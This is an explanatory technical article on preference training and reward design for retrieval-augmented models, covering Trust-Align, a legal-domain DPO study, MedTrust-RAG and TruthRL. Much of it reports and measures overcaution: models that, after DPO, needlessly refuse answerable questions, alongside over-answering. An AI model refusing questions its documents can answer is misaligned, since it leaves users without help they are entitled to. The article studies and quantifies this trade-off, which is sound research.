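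Until someone directly tests preference pairs whose mix of errors matches the profile, a developer can use the profile to choose which errors to include without assuming that the pairs should match its percentages. There is a clearer justification for taking rejected answers from the model's own output and changing only the faulty words to produce the preferred answers than for any particular ratio of errors. Counting contradictions and additions separately in the trained model's answers would then show whether each had become less frequent, since the overall error rate could fall even if one of them had not improved.

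## Can preference training teach a small model when to answer, refuse and cite?

Preference training can make a small model better at citing its documents and at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but it can also make the model refuse too often. After one such training run, Llama-3.2-1B answered only half of the questions its documents could answer and still answered a quarter of the questions they couldn't. Training on the good answers alone gave it a better overall score than preference training did.

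These results come from Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, which makes unusually direct use of an error profile. The researchers counted how often each type of error occurred in one model's output and used the counts to choose the rejected answers.

### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Song and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, a dataset whose answers are lists of names. They favoured questions that a language model rated as hard to answer without documents. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together covered the expected answer as well as all 100 did.

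They then paired answerable questions with different mixtures of supporting and irrelevant documents. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but did not contain the answer, which is a harder test than unrelated text. They also shuffled the documents so that a model could not learn to favour certain citation numbers. This produced about 70,000 sets, each with a question and five documents.

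To create the preferred answers, GPT-4 combined the expected claims that the documents supported into natural sentences. Software then attached to each sentence the smallest set of documents it could find that covered the sentence's claims. If the documents supported none of the expected claims, the preferred answer was a fixed refusal sentence.

The rejected answers came from a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same three datasets. It answered all 70,000 sets, and 40,985 of its responses contained at least one error. The researchers scored these responses for severity and kept roughly the worst half, which gave about 19,000 pairs for DPO.

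### Scoring the errors

A response's severity is the sum, over the five types of error, of the type's weight times how badly the response commits it:

severity = Σ (weight of the type × extent of the error)

| Error | Responses | Weight | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 8,786 | 0.50 | 1 if present |
| Over-answering | 13,067 | 0.50 | 1 if present |
| Redundant citation | 12,656 | 0.34 | 1 − citation precision |
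| Improper citation | 9,592 | 0.26 | 1 − citation recall |
| Inaccurate answer | 14,783 | 0.40 | 1 − correctness |

Citation precision is the share of citations that are not redundant. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited documents support.

Suppose a user asks for the library's opening time and borrowing limit, and document 1 gives both. The model writes that the library opens at 9 a.m., citing documents 1 and 4, and that members may borrow ten books, citing document 1. Document 4 is irrelevant, so one of the three citations is redundant. One of the two statements has support, and the answer covers one of the two expected claims. The score is:

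0.34 × 1/3 + 0.26 × 1/2 + 0.40 × 1/2 ≈ 0.44

A needless refusal scores 0.50, so it would rank as slightly worse than giving the wrong borrowing limit.

Song and colleagues describe the weights as each type's share of all 40,985 hallucinated responses, but that would give inaccurate answers a weight of 0.36, not 0.40. The weights of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40 are instead shares of 37,031, the sum of the counts for the last three types in the table, which can occur together in one response. The same calculation would give the two refusal errors weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so their equal weights of 0.50 appear to have been chosen rather than calculated.

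Under this scoring, common types of error get more weight, even if they do little harm. Every over-answer scores exactly 0.50, so ranking by score cannot separate the worst ones from the rest. An invented drug dose and a harmless guess would be equally likely to be selected for the training data.

The rejected answers also reflect the typical mistakes of one model, but the researchers used them to train Qwen, Phi and newer Llama models, which may make different mistakes.

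### Results for small models

The table gives Trust-Scores on ASQA. The score combines refusal, correctness and citation. The SFT models learned only from the preferred answers. The last two columns show how the share of questions answered changed from SFT to DPO.

| Model | Trust-Score, untrained | SFT | DPO | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
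| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.8 | 51.4 | 54.8 | 90% → 80% | 72% → 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.3 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 74% → 50% | 46% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 85% → 81% | 67% → 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 63.4 | 70.1 | 79% → 89% | 49% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.9 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 83% → 61% | 62% → 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 48.3 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 77% → 77% | 48% → 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 90% → 77% | 63% → 45% |
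| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 76% → 71% | 47% → 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 80% → 68% | 49% → 35% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. It raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's score by 28.6 points, and DPO added 3.4. DPO beat SFT in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on ASQA.

The gap between the last two columns shows how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B had almost no gap. After SFT the gap was between 17 and 31 percentage points, and after DPO between 22 and 34. DPO widened it for seven of the nine models. But seven of the nine also answered fewer questions of both kinds after DPO, so the training partly taught them to answer less often regardless of the kind of question.

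Many developers would see a smaller improvement from training than these scores suggest, because the instruction to refuse made some untrained models refuse almost everything. With an ordinary prompt, untrained Llama-3-8B scored 58.5 instead of 39.4, which reduces the gain from 30 points to 11. For Llama-2-7B, the ordinary prompt raised the untrained score from 8.8 to 47.9.

The same entailment model labelled the training documents and scored the tests, so the trained models may have learned some of its mistakes. Song and colleagues repeated the ASQA test using only string matching to decide which questions were answerable. The trained Llama-3-8B then scored 64.9, and the untrained model with the ordinary prompt scored 61.8. An accidental match can make an unanswerable question count as answerable, which penalises a model for correctly refusing it, so this version probably understates the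 benefit of training.

### What the extra caution costs

Llama-3.2-1B shows the trade-off most clearly. It answered 63.8 percent of the ASQA questions after SFT, close to the 64.3 percent that were answerable, but only 41.7 percent after DPO.

DPO raised the number of correct refusals from 183 to 250 out of 338 unanswerable questions, but it also lowered the number of answerable questions that the model answered from 450 to 307 out of 610. The model therefore gave 67 fewer over-answers and 143 more needless refusals. On these figures, DPO is the better choice only if a developer considers an over-answer more than twice as bad as a needless refusal.

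The answers lost with DPO were not especially poor. When the SFT model answered an answerable question, it covered about 62 percent of the expected claims on average, compared with 63 percent for the DPO model. The average should have risen more if DPO had mainly taught the model to drop its weakest answers.

On ELI5, 20.7 percent of the 1,000 questions were answerable, but the trained model answered only 9.6 percent. Calculating the counts from the published scores gives 47 answers to answerable questions and 49 to unanswerable ones, which the model should have refused. It also refused 160 answerable questions. The SFT version answered 20.5 percent, again close to the ideal, but more than half of its answers were to unanswerable questions.

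Song and colleagues also tested the models on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training. After DPO, Llama-3.2-3B answered 78 percent of all ASQA questions but only 7 percent of the ExpertQA questions, although 31 percent of those were answerable. Its refusal score implies that it answered only about 19 percent of the answerable ones. Its Trust-Score still rose from 41.0 before training to 49.0, partly because the few answers it gave had good citations.

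Using fewer pairs reduced the problem for Llama-3.2-1B. When Song and colleagues kept only the most severe quarter of the faulty responses, rather than the most severe half, the model answered 62 percent of the answerable ASQA questions and 33 percent of the unanswerable ones. Its Trust-Score rose to 62.2, above the SFT version's 60.9. The smaller set also gave Llama-3-8B its best results on QAMPARI and ELI5. They suggest that the less severe examples repeat much of the same information and may lead to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

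### Citations

Citation improved the most with training. Before training, the documents that Llama-3.2-1B cited supported only 8 percent of its statements on ASQA. SFT raised this to 78 percent, and DPO raised it to 81 percent. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figure was 62 percent after SFT, but DPO lowered it to 53 percent.

For the larger models, DPO mainly removed redundant citations. Llama-3-8B's citation precision rose from 76 percent after SFT to 88 percent after DPO, while its citation recall rose only from 86 to 89 percent. Removing redundant citations makes an answer quicker to check but does not make its statements better supported.

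An unsupported statement in this test is not always a hallucination, because another retrieved document might support it. For QAMPARI, Song and colleagues also checked whether the wrong names in a model's answers appeared anywhere in the documents. In the trained Llama-3-8B's faulty answers, 4 percent of the wrong names were absent from the documents, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4. The trained model's remaining mistakes were therefore mostly names wrongly picked from the documents, which are closer to misreadings than to inventions. The figure for the untrained Llama-3-8B was 16 percent, but it answered only about 24 of the answerable questions, too few for a useful comparison.

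### Does each type of error need its own pairs?

Song and colleagues tested whether each type of pair mattered by retraining Llama-2-7B with one group of errors left out each time. They also trained a version without the augmented set, which was all the extra mixtures of documents they had created to provoke errors.

| Training data | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.5 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
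| No inaccurate answers | 66.1 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| No citation errors | 66.0 | 50.8 | 43.3 |
| No refusal errors | 66.2 | 51.3 | 42.7 |
| No augmented set | 66.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

The researchers conclude that every type is important, because removing any of them lowered the score. But on ASQA, removing one group lowered the score by 1.3 to 1.5 points, and removing the whole augmented set lowered it by only 1.5. If each group contributed separately, removing the whole set should have lowered the score by about 4.3 points, the sum of the three individual losses. On ELI5, the version without inaccurate answers scored lower than the one without the augmented set.

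The effects on refusal are just as hard to separate. Removing the refusal errors lowered the ASQA refusal score by 2.8 points, removing the inaccurate answers lowered it by 2.4, and removing the citation errors lowered it by 2.2. All the reduced versions also answered more of the questions, 77 to 79 percent compared with 65 percent for the full version.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The paper gives two QAMPARI scores, 51.0 and 51.8, for what appears to be the same fully trained model. That 0.8-point gap is larger than the half point lost by removing the refusal errors.

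When Song and colleagues removed every unanswerable question from the training data, both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B answered all 948 ASQA questions. A model evidently needs examples of refusal to learn to refuse, but the tests do not show how many it needs or whether that number should depend on the error profile.

The researchers also compared their pairs with ones made by having GPT-4 find the mistakes in an existing answer and correct them with as few changes as possible. Training on those pairs gave scores 1.3 points lower on ASQA, 1.8 lower on QAMPARI and 4.1 lower on ELI5. This is some evidence against changing only the faulty words, but the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways, including which model checked the citations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of small edits.

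### Swapping the preference with the context

A much simpler set of preference pairs almost eliminated both kinds of refusal error, though in an easier test. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on 1,918 questions about Australian law. Each question appeared twice, once with the right passage and once with a random passage from an unrelated document. Each pair contained the reference answer and a refusal, with the reference answer preferred when the passage was right and the refusal preferred when it was wrong.

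With this design, the model can lower its average DPO loss only by responding differently to the two passages. If it became generally more or less cautious, changing the relative probability of answering by the same amount in both prompts, the loss on one pair would rise by at least as much as it fell on the other, and the average could never fall below its starting value of 0.69.

| Prompt and training | Refused with the right passage | Refused with the wrong passage |
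|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to refuse if necessary | 53.2% | 87.3% |
| After DPO | 1.5% | 99.3% |

Before training, changing the wording of the prompt only replaced one error with the other. When Maniyar and colleagues removed the instruction to refuse, the model almost always answered when given the right passage, which shows that it could use the text. When given the wrong passage, it produced what they call "responses" in 79 percent of cases. The typical responses they quote state that the context does not provide the requested details, which is a refusal in different words, so the 79 percent is not an over-answering rate. Other responses contained invented or assumed answers, but the paper does not give a clear count.

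DPO therefore fixed the problem when the wrong passage came from an unrelated document, which a model can detect by checking whether the passage and the question share a subject. Trust-Align's test was harder because its documents came from a search for the question. The same 1-billion-parameter model answered 26 percent of the unanswerable questions in that test, compared with 0.7 percent in the legal test. The legal model was also trained and tested on one narrow kind of question, which made its task easier.

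Maniyar and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, giving the model the top four search results, but they measured only how similar its answers were to the reference answers. Similarity rose from 0.848 to 0.866, out of a maximum of 1. They had improved the search at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from DPO. They report no refusal rates for this test. In one example, the untrained model tried to answer a question about a criminal case from unrelated treaty provisions, while the trained model correctly declined to answer.

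The test set was also small, with 150 questions. Neither 53.2 nor 1.5 percent of 150 is a whole number, so those two rates may have been calculated from a different total. The drop between them is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

### Changes by type of error in medicine

Trust-Align's results do not include a rate for each type of error before and after training. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on medical multiple-choice questions.

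In this system, a verifier model reads the retrieved documents and either writes reasoning with citations or refuses because the evidence is insufficient. When it refuses, it describes what is missing and the system searches again, up to three times. A second model then chooses an answer based on the verified reasoning. If every search fails, the second model answers from memory, so the user always gets an answer.

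Ning and colleagues trained the verifier with DPO on about 17,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote the preferred reasoning and the justified refusals. Qwen3-4B wrote most of the rejected responses, which covered four types of error.

| Type | What the verifier does wrong | Result of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | Writes statements that the cited documents do not support | Fell from 57.9% to 43.0% on MedQA |
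| Over-refusal | Calls the evidence insufficient when it is sufficient | Fell from 63.3% to 49.1% on MedMCQA |
| Missing answer | Leaves out what the second model needs to choose correctly | Fell by 8.1 points on MedQA and 6.7 on MMLU-Med |
| Misattribution | Cites the wrong document when another one supports the statement | 0.6% on MedQA after training |

Faulty reasoning and over-refusal each fell by roughly a quarter, but both remained common. SFT reduced the errors less than DPO in most cases. The entailment model used to identify faulty responses had also helped select the training examples, so human readers might have found a smaller improvement. Ning and colleagues do not say which of their two models the rates are for.

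The list of errors has no category for accepting insufficient evidence, the verifier's equivalent of over-answering. Over-refusal could therefore have fallen partly because the verifier became more willing to accept any evidence. The system's accuracy makes this somewhat less likely, since DPO raised the average over three medical tests from SFT's 62.3 percent to 64.1 percent for Llama, and from 71.3 to 72.6 percent for Qwen. But multiple-choice accuracy does not show whether the documents supported the chosen option, and the second model could sometimes have answered correctly from memory.

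### Rewarding abstention separately

A developer using preference pairs can influence the balance between answering and refusing only indirectly, by choosing the examples. Reinforcement learning lets the developer set the reward for a refusal directly. *TruthRL* (2025) does this with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with its group's average.

*TruthRL* tests a binary reward, which gives −1 to both hallucinations and abstentions, and a ternary reward, which gives −1 to hallucinations and 0 to abstentions. In a group with one of each, both score the average under the binary reward, so training does not favor the abstention. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above it and the hallucination below. In the experiments, abstention soon fell almost to zero with the binary reward but remained at a meaningful level with the ternary reward.

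If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. The binary reward also gives −1 for abstaining, so answering is never worse and the model should always guess. The ternary reward gives 0 for abstaining, so answering is better only when p is above one half.

A developer who wants more caution can raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to k. Answering is then worthwhile only if:

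p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to say "I don't know" for a competition that used the same scoring but with a penalty of 1.

For answers from documents, the reward would also need to take the documents into account. If software only checks whether the answer is correct, a correct answer from memory earns the full reward even when the passages do not support it, so the reward can encourage over-answering. An abstention earns 0 whether or not the passages contain the answer. A stricter reward would treat unsupported answers as wrong and score a needless refusal lower than a justified one. To apply it, the developer needs to know which training questions are answerable from the documents, and Trust-Align's 70,000 question-document sets already include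 that label.
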